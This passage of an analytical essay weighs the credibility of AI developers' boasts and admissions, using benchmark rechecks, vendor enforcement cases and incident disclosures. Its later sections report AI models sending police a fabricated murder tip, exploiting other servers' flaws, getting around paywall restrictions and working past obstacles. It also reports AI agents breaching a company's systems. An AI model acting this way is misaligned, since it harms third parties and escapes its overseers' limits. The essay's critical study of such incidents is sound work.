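Companies can make good news more believable by adding details that investors can later check. Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003), in *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, divided the statements that accompany forecasts into verifiable statements and "soft talk". If a company expects higher profits, saying that it will sell 40,000 units by June is verifiable, while saying that customers love its new product is soft talk. Bad-news forecasts always moved share prices, but good-news forecasts did so only when they came with verifiable statements. Companies seemed to understand this, because they added verifiable statements more often to good news than to bad, while using soft talk about equally often with both.

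These results show what investors believed, and investors can be wrong, but they had a good reason to prefer checkable details. A company that invents a rise in profits must also invent the unit sales, and later explain why those sales are missing. Details therefore burden a company making a false claim more than one making a true claim, as Spence's theory requires. An AI developer could provide such details by replacing "excellent at programming" with a list of tasks, the share the model completed, and the number of attempts it had at each. Details that nobody can check, such as an anecdote about an unnamed customer, would add much less credibility.

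### Drug trials and their sponsors

A pharmaceutical company that pays for a trial of its own drug hopes for a favorable result. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that evaluates medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded trials reported favorable results about 1.27 times as often as other trials, and favorable conclusions about 1.34 times as often.

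The right discount for an industry claim depends on why industry trials report success 1.27 times as often as independent trials, so it would be wrong to divide every claim by 1.27. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials report success for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Then 50% of independent trials report success, and a reported success has a likelihood ratio of 4. At 1.27 times that rate, 63.5% of industry trials would report success. This could be because they report success for 47% of the drugs that don't work, which would cut the likelihood ratio to 1.7. Or it could be because companies pay for trials only of their more promising drugs, so that about 72% of the drugs they test work. In that case the likelihood ratio would still be 4, and a favorable result would need no discount.

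*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of the trials with only industry funding favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. These figures have the same ambiguity, and journals and readers may also prefer to cite successes.

Sponsorship can affect a trial's conclusions without inflating its measurements. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Studies without industry money measured larger benefits, yet only 75% of them reached conclusions favoring the drug, compared with 95% of those with industry money. The comparison included only 47 studies, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is still a good reason to read a sponsor's measurements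 before its conclusions.

Antidepressant trials offer a rare chance to calculate a likelihood ratio. Companies seeking approval for a drug have to register its trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose files therefore include results that never reached a journal. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* describes a comparison of these files with the published articles for 74 trials of 12 drugs. The FDA judged that 38 trials had succeeded and 36 had failed or were questionable. The companies and their researchers reported them as follows:

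| In the journals | FDA: success | FDA: failure or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published as a success | 37 | 11 |
| Published as a failure | 0 | 3 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |

A successful trial was about 3.2 times as likely as an unsuccessful one to produce a favorable article, a likelihood ratio of (37/38) / (11/36). A reader who began 50% confident that a trial had succeeded should therefore have become about 76% confident after reading a favorable article.

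Published failures look more reliable, since all three were true, but three cases are too few to show how much more reliable. If companies wrongly reported 5% of successful trials as failures, there would still be about one chance in seven of finding no such errors among 38 trials. At that error rate, the likelihood ratio of an admitted failure would be only 1.7, compared with about 8 if the error rate were 1%. Statements against interest are often hard to evaluate because sources make so few of them.

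The strongest evidence that a drug trial had failed or had questionable results was that the company had not published it. Companies left 61% of these trials unpublished, compared with under 3% of successful ones, which made them about 23 times as likely to go unpublished. Readers could use this evidence only if they knew the trial existed, and those who read only journals would not.

### From forecasts to likelihood ratios, and to AI

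The forecast errors that Cohen and colleagues measured also allow a rough calculation. Assume that errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a typical size of σ. The evidence that a forecast provides for its own figure, against a rival figure that differs by g, is then

likelihood ratio = exp(g² / 2σ²)

For the fifth of forecasts closest to the results, σ was about 0.25% of the share price for bad news and 0.60% for good news. For the fifth furthest away, it was 0.40% and 0.66%. If the rival figure differs by 0.5% of the share price, the ratios are:

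| When the company made the forecast | Bad news | Good news | Extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the results | 7.3 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Furthest from the results | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The extra weight depends heavily on the size of the difference. If g were 0.25% of the share price, the figure in the top row would fall from 5.2 to about 1.5. These numbers also measure only noise, so if Hurwitz is right that companies understate bad news, investors should first adjust the forecast downward.

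The stock-rating studies can't supply a comparable figure. An investor who knows that one group's "buy" ratings earned 8 points more a year still doesn't know how often each group recommended bad stocks. Calculating a ratio would require sorting all the stocks analysts covered into good and bad, then counting the ratings each group gave them.

These numbers don't transfer directly to AI developers. Auditors check a company's earnings within months of its forecast, and an American executive who knowingly publishes a false forecast can face criminal penalties. AI companies' claims about their models rarely face such checks outside securities filings, so their boasts may deserve more skepticism than good-news forecasts do. Their admissions may also be less reliable, because a developer that expects nobody to check has less reason to repeat its own tests.

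The direction of the errors is more likely to carry over. A company under pressure to disclose a problem can often gain by admitting it but understating its size. If a developer reports that its model deletes files in one session out of 1,000, a customer has good reason to believe the fault exists but should allow for a higher rate. A developer that predicts modest results for its next model may simply want to beat expectations.

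The antidepressant comparison was possible only because the FDA had a list of trials independent of what companies chose to publish. Outsiders usually have no such list of AI tests. If a developer tests a model on 30 benchmarks and publishes 12 of the scores, customers may never learn that the other 18 exist.

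## Favourable claims by AI developers and vendors, checked

When a developer publishes a benchmark score, outsiders can sometimes run the same test and compare. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, did this with GPQA Diamond, a 198-question selection from the graduate-level science benchmark described earlier. It chose the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Mistral's published score came from an outside tester whose result the company endorsed. The other seven developers had measured their own models:

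| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |

Epoch found no significant difference for any model. It divided each gap by the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in Epoch's own score. For GPT-5, the gap was 1.2 points and the standard error was 2.2 points, so the gap was only 0.55 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which here takes a gap of 1.96 standard errors.

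A test like this can easily miss a modest exaggeration. If OpenAI had inflated GPT-5's score by 3 points, Epoch would have had only about a 28% chance of detecting it. The score would have had to be inflated by about 6 points for Epoch to have an 80% chance.

Six of the seven models' gaps favored the developer, and the average gap was 1.1 points. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 3.1 points, so these developers may have exaggerated slightly but probably not by much. The noise may be smaller than this interval implies, because standard errors usually allow for luck in which questions a benchmark contains, but Epoch and the developers used the same questions.

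These scores are good evidence even though they served their sources' interests. They typically differed from Epoch's by about 1.5 points. By the bell-curve formula used earlier for earnings forecasts, a published score of 85 is about 7 times as likely from a model that Epoch would score at 85 as from one it would score at 82. That figure is imprecise because it rests on only seven models, but it is far above the ratio of 1.5 in the boastful developer example. An admission about something equally easy to check could not deserve much more weight than these scores.

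Few scores get such a check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure, 94 differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The comparison includes outsiders who disagree with one another and makes no allowance for chance or different test settings, so it does not show that half of developers' scores are wrong. Readers can rarely tell why two scores differ. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders supplied about 17% of them.

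### Scores for a model that nobody could use

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark on which most rivals solved about 2%. Epoch, which created the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

OpenAI probably did not invent the higher figure. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that the announcement had included two scores, at most 10% and at least 25%. He did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score. The company might have used extreme amounts of computing, extra tools or a majority vote among many attempts, but he was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. The benchmark had also grown from 180 problems to 290. According to BusinessGhana, an OpenAI employee said the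 company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use.

A second benchmark supports this account. The nonprofit ARC Prize, rather than OpenAI, tested both the December preview and the released version of o3 on visual puzzles. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 76% and 88% for the preview, depending on how much computing it could use, and 41% and 53% for the released version at its low and medium settings. OpenAI confirmed that it had released a different model and that customers could not buy as much computing as the preview had used.

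So OpenAI's claim was probably true of a system in its laboratory but not of the product that many readers had in mind. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that Glazer even expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, when he heard the 25% figure. Then OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini, which had scored 32% in the company's own tests and 11% in Epoch's. The post's writer, a former olympiad medalist, could not find a recent olympiad problem that o3-mini solved. He thought this was mainly because FrontierMath problems require a number or another short answer, while olympiad problems require proofs.

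The benchmark was not entirely independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI paid for 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the solutions except those to a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch still published a result that embarrassed its funder, which is a reason to believe the 10% figure. But neither figure was exact, because the benchmark contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

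Test conditions mattered just as much when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company reported a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test from ARC Prize. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that ARC Prize independently measured 99.9%, but only with a powerful harness (software that gives a model tools and organizes its work). With the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 63%, still well ahead of every other public model.

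Forlini also compared archived copies of the launch post. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented facts, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%. The mathematics score of a rival Anthropic model went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some changes helped competitors, and OpenAI described them all as corrections. The post did say that its scores were the highest at any level of effort, so a careful reader could tell they were best cases.

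Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, offer a useful way to think about such gaps. They treat a score as a sum:

score = ability + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + chance

Repeating a test many times averages out only the last term. A developer and an outsider who choose different settings can both report honestly, even if the developer's total is high and the outsider's is low. Jo and Wilson conclude that a score is an inference about ability and depends on a theory of what ability means. The relevant settings for a customer are the ones the customer will use.

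### Choosing what to enter and what to compare

Meta went further than OpenAI when it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In the launch text, which Willison reproduces, Meta attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, but it released a different version.

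In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the entry to please human voters. The site then tested the ordinary version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version finished below several older rivals, and quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview excerpted by Willison that tuning a version to reach the top had been "relatively easy" and that the released model had no such tuning.

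Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Certain companies could test variants privately and publish only the best result. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a typical chance error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high, even if nobody had falsified anything. Several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and they disclose this. The paper's count of variants is easier to trust than its assessment of how unfair the leaderboard is, because LMArena could have contradicted a wrong count.

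Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that "Results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Maverick's self-reported GPQA score was still within 3 points of Epoch's. That gap was the largest of the seven, but chance could easily explain it. The same launch therefore included one score that roughly held up and another from which customers could learn little about the product.

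Lawrence Chan's July 2024 article *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* shows how a launch can mislead even when every number is right. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with the original GPT-4, released a year earlier. By then OpenAI was selling an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested. Anthropic used the scores OpenAI had published and mentioned in a footnote that other researchers had got higher ones.

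When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after prompting the model to reason step by step, but it showed rival models' scores without such prompting. Without that prompting, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, 1.5 points lower. OpenAI's post also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's launch, and Chan suspected that GPT-4o had scored lower than Opus on some of the others.

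Chan, a safety researcher who evaluates models, concluded that specific benchmark claims are "almost always correct" while headlines are often misleading. That fits Epoch's results and suggests that "this model scored 88.7% with step-by-step prompting" calls for very little skepticism, whereas "this is the best model" calls for a lot, because the developer chose the rivals, the tests and the conditions.

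### The Erdős problems

Some boasts are about an achievement instead of a score. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand unsolved problems when he died in 1996, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website which are still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI researcher posted that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

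Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake. Finding the papers was still useful, because papers on obscure problems are scattered and use inconsistent terms.

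The error probably came as much from hope as from calculation, because Bloom was certain to notice it and anyone could look up the papers. Two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made the same mistake with nothing to sell. On Christmas morning they announced that an AI model had solved Problem 333. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the episode and quotes Barreto asking users to search the literature more carefully.

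Figures published in January 2026 show how likely this error was. A team led by Google DeepMind had run its Gemini model on 700 of the site's open problems, and it reported four new solutions and nine that other people had already published. On that record, a correct answer to an "open" problem had only about a 31% chance of being new. Someone who heard Weil's announcement should have asked about the literature search before the mathematics.

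By then the boast was starting to come true. On 4 January Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. This time OpenAI published the proof with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians examined it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a top journal without hesitation. OpenAI had as much to gain from this claim as from the one in October, but the mathematicians risked their own reputations by endorsing it.

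### Proofs that need no trust

A computer-checked proof makes even those endorsements unnecessary. The mathematician or AI model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Anyone can rerun the program, and the result doesn't depend on whether the company that supplied the proof stands to gain or lose money.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another less than four hours later. The theorem concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in plus and minus signs, but the determinant is easy to calculate for large tables and mathematicians had suspected since the 1970s that the permanent is not. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the two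 companies proved that the number of additions and multiplications for an n-by-n table must grow at least as fast as

- exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) in Anthropic's proof
- exp(c (log n)^(5/4)) in OpenAI's proof

where c is some positive constant. Any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰, equals exp(100 log n), and both expressions eventually overtake it because their exponents grow faster than log n.

Anthropic's proof came with about 73,000 lines of Lean. Readers must still confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper, as *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) explains. A company could in principle change a definition and prove something easier under a famous name, but reading the definitions and the final statement takes far less work than reading the whole proof. A proof from OpenAI, a competitor with no reason to help Anthropic, also corroborates the result. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*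 (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas and differ at key points.

Once a proof has passed a check, a company's self-serving claim that the theorem is true is about as good evidence as a statement against interest. If the theorem were false, the company would have almost no chance of producing a proof that passed, however much it wanted to. The likelihood ratio is therefore enormous for both kinds of claim.

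Other parts of the announcement still depend on the company's word. Lean cannot show how many attempts failed, what the work cost or how much guidance people gave. The company's staff might have steered the model in ways they did not mention, though it is hard to believe that they secretly solved a problem that had defeated specialists for over forty years and then credited the model. A proof checker also cannot settle a dispute over how OpenAI came to work on another problem. OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict an infinite speed. Scientific American reports that Lean certification "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using. OpenAI denies this.

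Some results are quick to check without Lean. According to Fortune (2026), mathematicians had verified one such result by the morning after an Anthropic employee announced it in July 2026. It concerned the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed. Most claims about AI can't be checked so easily. For example, no program can confirm that a model gives good legal advice.

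### Vendors in trouble with regulators

Vendors sell products built on AI, often to customers who cannot test them. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, have both pursued vendors for false claims.

| Company | Agency and year | What the company claimed | What the agency found or alleged |
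|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to help choose investments | It had no such capability |
| DoNotPay | FTC, 2024 | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer |
| Presto Automation | SEC, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders |
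| Nate | SEC, 2025 | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Workers overseas completed them by hand |
| Workado | FTC, 2025 | Its detector recognized AI-written text with 98% accuracy | The accuracy was 53% on general text |

Workado's claim was precise but badly wrong. If the detector were 98% accurate on both human and AI writing, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.02, or 49, in favor of AI authorship. At 53% accuracy, the ratio is 0.53 / 0.47, or about 1.1, so a teacher would have learned almost nothing from a flag. The FTC alleged that the company had developed the detector for academic writing but advertised it for all kinds of text.

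The penalties were often small. Delphia paid $225,000 and DoNotPay $193,000. If a vendor thought it had a 5% chance of a $225,000 penalty, its expected cost would be about $11,000, which a single new customer might cover. The risk can be much greater for individuals. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges against Nate's founder, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by misleading investors.

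Like the registry of false confessions, these cases show that a certain kind of falsehood happens and how it works, but not how often it happens. The agencies pick cases they expect to win, so nearly all the claims they pursue are false or unsupported. If there were 5,000 vendors, the agencies could bring the same 20 cases whether 50 vendors were misleading their customers or 2,500 were.

### How soon a claim meets a test

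The record looks different for different types of claim, mainly because outsiders can check some of them sooner than others:

| Type of claim | When outsiders can check it | How it tends to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable score | Within days, once the model is public | The developer used another version or better settings |
| Demonstration | Within hours for some proofs, much later for most products | The result is not new, or people did part of the work |
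| Forecast | When the date arrives | The product or the date changes |
| Workplace effect | After months of comparison with similar workers | One task stands in for a whole job |

Only the first type has anything like a measured error rate, and that rate comes from seven models on one benchmark. A benchmark score is also weaker evidence if the model is not yet public. When Meta launched Llama 4, it announced that a larger model, Behemoth, outperformed three leading rivals on several science and mathematics tests, but Behemoth was still in training and nobody outside Meta could use it.

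A company that announces an unreleased model is partly forecasting what customers will get, and the o3 preview was a poor forecast. Executives' predictions of when AI will match human abilities are even harder to check, because most of the predicted dates have not arrived. But AI has advanced fast enough that some exaggerated claims were only premature. Glazer was wrong to expect olympiad gold from o3, but by mid-2025 other models had solved five of the six olympiad problems. Weil's ten solutions were not new, but within three months a model had produced a new one. There is therefore less reason to discount a claim about next year's models than the same claim about today's.

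Claims about workplace effects need the most careful reading. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, published *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, an experiment with GitHub's own programming assistant. Programmers with the assistant finished a task in 55.8% less time than those without it. The experiment had a proper comparison group, but everyone did the same small job, writing a simple web server, so it did not test whether an employer would save 55.8% of its programmers' time. If similar work filled a third of a programmer's week, the assistant would save about 19% of the week, and less if colleagues had to correct the code.

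## Unfavourable admissions by AI developers

AI developers also publish facts that could lose them customers. They have ranked a rival's model above their own, abandoned a benchmark they had built, and reported that a model sent false information to the police. Signalling theory suggests five questions to ask about any such admission. Who stood to lose if people believed it? Might anyone have welcomed it? Did the developer have to disclose it, or expect it to come out anyway? Was the developer in a position to know whether it was true? What evidence supports it apart from the developer's word?

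An admission is voluntary if the developer could have stayed silent and the fact would probably not have come out. It is pre-emptive if the developer expected someone else to reveal the fact and spoke first, a tactic called stealing thunder. It is compelled if the law, or evidence others already held, left the developer little choice.

A voluntary admission is more credible because it harms the developer, who could have avoided that harm by staying silent. A pre-emptive admission is believable mainly because someone else can check it. A compelled admission is credible mostly because lying is penalised, which also makes any good news in the same document more credible.

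### OpenAI ranks a rival first

In September 2025 OpenAI released a benchmark of professional work on which a competitor's model did best. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and might produce a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work by the models and a human professional. They judged 47.6% of the work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as the human's or better, the highest share for any model tested.

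OpenAI stood to lose business from employers choosing between Claude and its own GPT-5. It also reported that GPT-5 had left stray black squares in more than half of the PDF files it made and serious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files. A better prompt removed the squares but reduced the PowerPoint figure only to 64%.

OpenAI even helped Claude by running it through Anthropic's own interface so that it could use a new feature for creating files. A company determined to finish first could have left that feature out and still reported the result truthfully.

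OpenAI published the ranking voluntarily, but other findings in the paper suited the company. GPT-5 was the best model at following instructions and calculating correctly, OpenAI's models had improved steadily, and the best models were approaching the quality of human experts. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, so investors may have cared much more about the comparison with experts than about which model came first.

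OpenAI's admission that Claude came first is a poor reason to believe that AI is close to matching professionals, because a developer might give up first place to make that larger claim more convincing. The grading itself is a better reason, though Patwardhan and colleagues state its limits. Each task came with full instructions, whereas real workers often have to find out what a client wants, and the models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

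OpenAI was well placed to know the ranking, because it collected nine comparisons for each model on each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. The main risk is honest error. Two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time, and some experts could have guessed which model they were grading, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. OpenAI published the 220 tasks, so outsiders can repeat the test. But a comparison took an expert over an hour on average, so repeating all 1,980 for one model could take about 2,000 hours.

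### Abandoning a benchmark

OpenAI made a different kind of admission in February 2026, about a test it had helped create. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates. Developers had since used it in many launches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it and urged others to stop too.

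One reason was that the benchmark wrongly failed good answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so if all of them were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%.

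This part of the announcement was hardly against OpenAI's interest. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which might have suggested that AI progress in programming was slowing. A faulty test would give developers a good excuse for the small increase.

The other, more damaging reason was that the problems and their solutions were public, and models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI first noticed this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a detail from the release notes for a later version of the software. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of GPT-5.2's score, so memory may have contributed noticeably to it. OpenAI could read that reasoning, so it was in a better position than outsiders to discover that the model had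 seen problems in training.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark: a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three recalled parts of problems or solutions word for word. The admission therefore also hurt competitors, perhaps Anthropic most of all, and a company may find it easier to discredit a test when a rival is winning. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* gives Claude Opus 4.5's score as 80.9%, the same as the best score that OpenAI cited.

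Clauday also reports that Opus scored only 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, and concludes that half of Opus's apparent skill came from leakage. The lower score does not show this, because SWE-bench Pro contains different problems, which may be harder.

OpenAI made the announcement voluntarily, but it was perhaps slightly pre-emptive, since outsiders could have found the same faults by examining the tests and questioning the models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark, labels it "Flawed" and refers to Epoch's own review. This supports OpenAI's general verdict, though not its exact figures. OpenAI's transcripts also show what the models remembered, which is more persuasive than the company's willingness to embarrass itself.

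### Google's two accounts of self-improvement

Google's October 2026 finding that AI was not significantly speeding up its research as a whole is harder to check because it relied on internal measurements. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. Google knows its research better than anyone else, but it still has to guess how quickly the work would have gone without AI.

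No law required the disclosure, but Google had promised something like it. According to Fortune (2025), the company agreed at a White House meeting in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models, including their safety evaluations and "significant limitations in performance". Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that it could break such a promise without immediate penalty, so the promise put some pressure on the company to disclose but did not force it to.

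Regulators had more reason than investors to welcome the finding. Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, was addressing a different audience in November when he called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's gains. Sina Tech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that in August the research firm SemiAnalysis had declared that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory and had no chance of catching up. Gemini researchers stuck the report on their desks as motivation, and after the success of the Gemini 4 models they wanted SemiAnalysis to retract it. Crediting self-improvement made the recovery look like the start of a trend. It also supported the case for heavy spending that DeepMind's chief strategy officer had made, according to Efrati.

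The two accounts differ partly because "recursive self-improvement" has more than one meaning. The News International describes it as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which happens at Google. Kavukcuoglu also described a stricter version, in which AI would form hypotheses, run experiments, train the next model and start again without human help. According to Sina Tech, he said Google had not reached this point. AI agents controlled some of the computing power used to develop Gemini and ran their own experiments with it, but they could not complete the whole cycle.

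A large gain on one task can mean only a small gain overall, as with GitHub's programming assistant. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to search for better algorithms, made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this reduced total training time by only about 1%.

Kavukcuoglu made other statements against his commercial interest. He said he had not yet seen AI produce a breakthrough comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also said he did not know whether self-improvement would speed up or run into diminishing returns. According to him, the team had chosen the research directions behind its recent successes six or seven months before those successes, which suggests that good human decisions contributed to them.

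These concessions are probably better evidence than his headline claim, because the opposite claims would have impressed his listeners more. They also match what Google told a more safety-minded audience in October, so it is fairly likely that Google had not automated its research end to end. This agreement adds less than an outside investigation would, because everyone involved worked for the same company.

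### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported an incident that outsiders would probably never have discovered. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages as part of an automated test. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission, which included the claim "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

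The tip went to spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that neither Anthropic nor the police knew about it until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and two days later published a report on this and several other incidents. Claude models had also exploited software flaws on other organizations' servers and got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee.

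Anthropic stood to lose customers by telling the police, since businesses want Claude to visit websites for them. It may also have hoped that governments would reward its openness. But the admission was voluntary, because Anthropic could have deleted or ignored the log entry, and the tip would probably have stayed in the spam folder.

Anthropic published the report partly to pre-empt disclosure by others. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Any of them could have gone public. In September, OpenAI had also disclosed six cases of unexpected or worrying behavior by its models, so journalists were already interested in the subject.

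The police then searched their records, found the tip, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. This is strong corroboration because the police had no reason to help Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for taking two months to tell them, calling the delay "unacceptable".

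Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police. The complaint is thus mainly about poor monitoring, although the remaining nine days are also a long time to keep quiet about false evidence in a murder case. Since Anthropic overlooked this for ten weeks, it may have overlooked other incidents, so the report is strong evidence that the incidents it describes happened but weak evidence that there were no others. Anthropic conceded something similar when it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these."

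Other parts of Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describe the incidents more favourably. The report calls their impact minimal and describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Some customers might take that word as praise. The police records support neither description. They show that one tip did no harm to an investigation, but the police spoke of "grieving families" and plainly did not think the matter trivial.

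### Confirming an intrusion

Anthropic's reply to the security startup Cathedral in October 2026 was a mixed statement, containing both an admission and a defense. Cathedral had announced that its AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached source code, conversations or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

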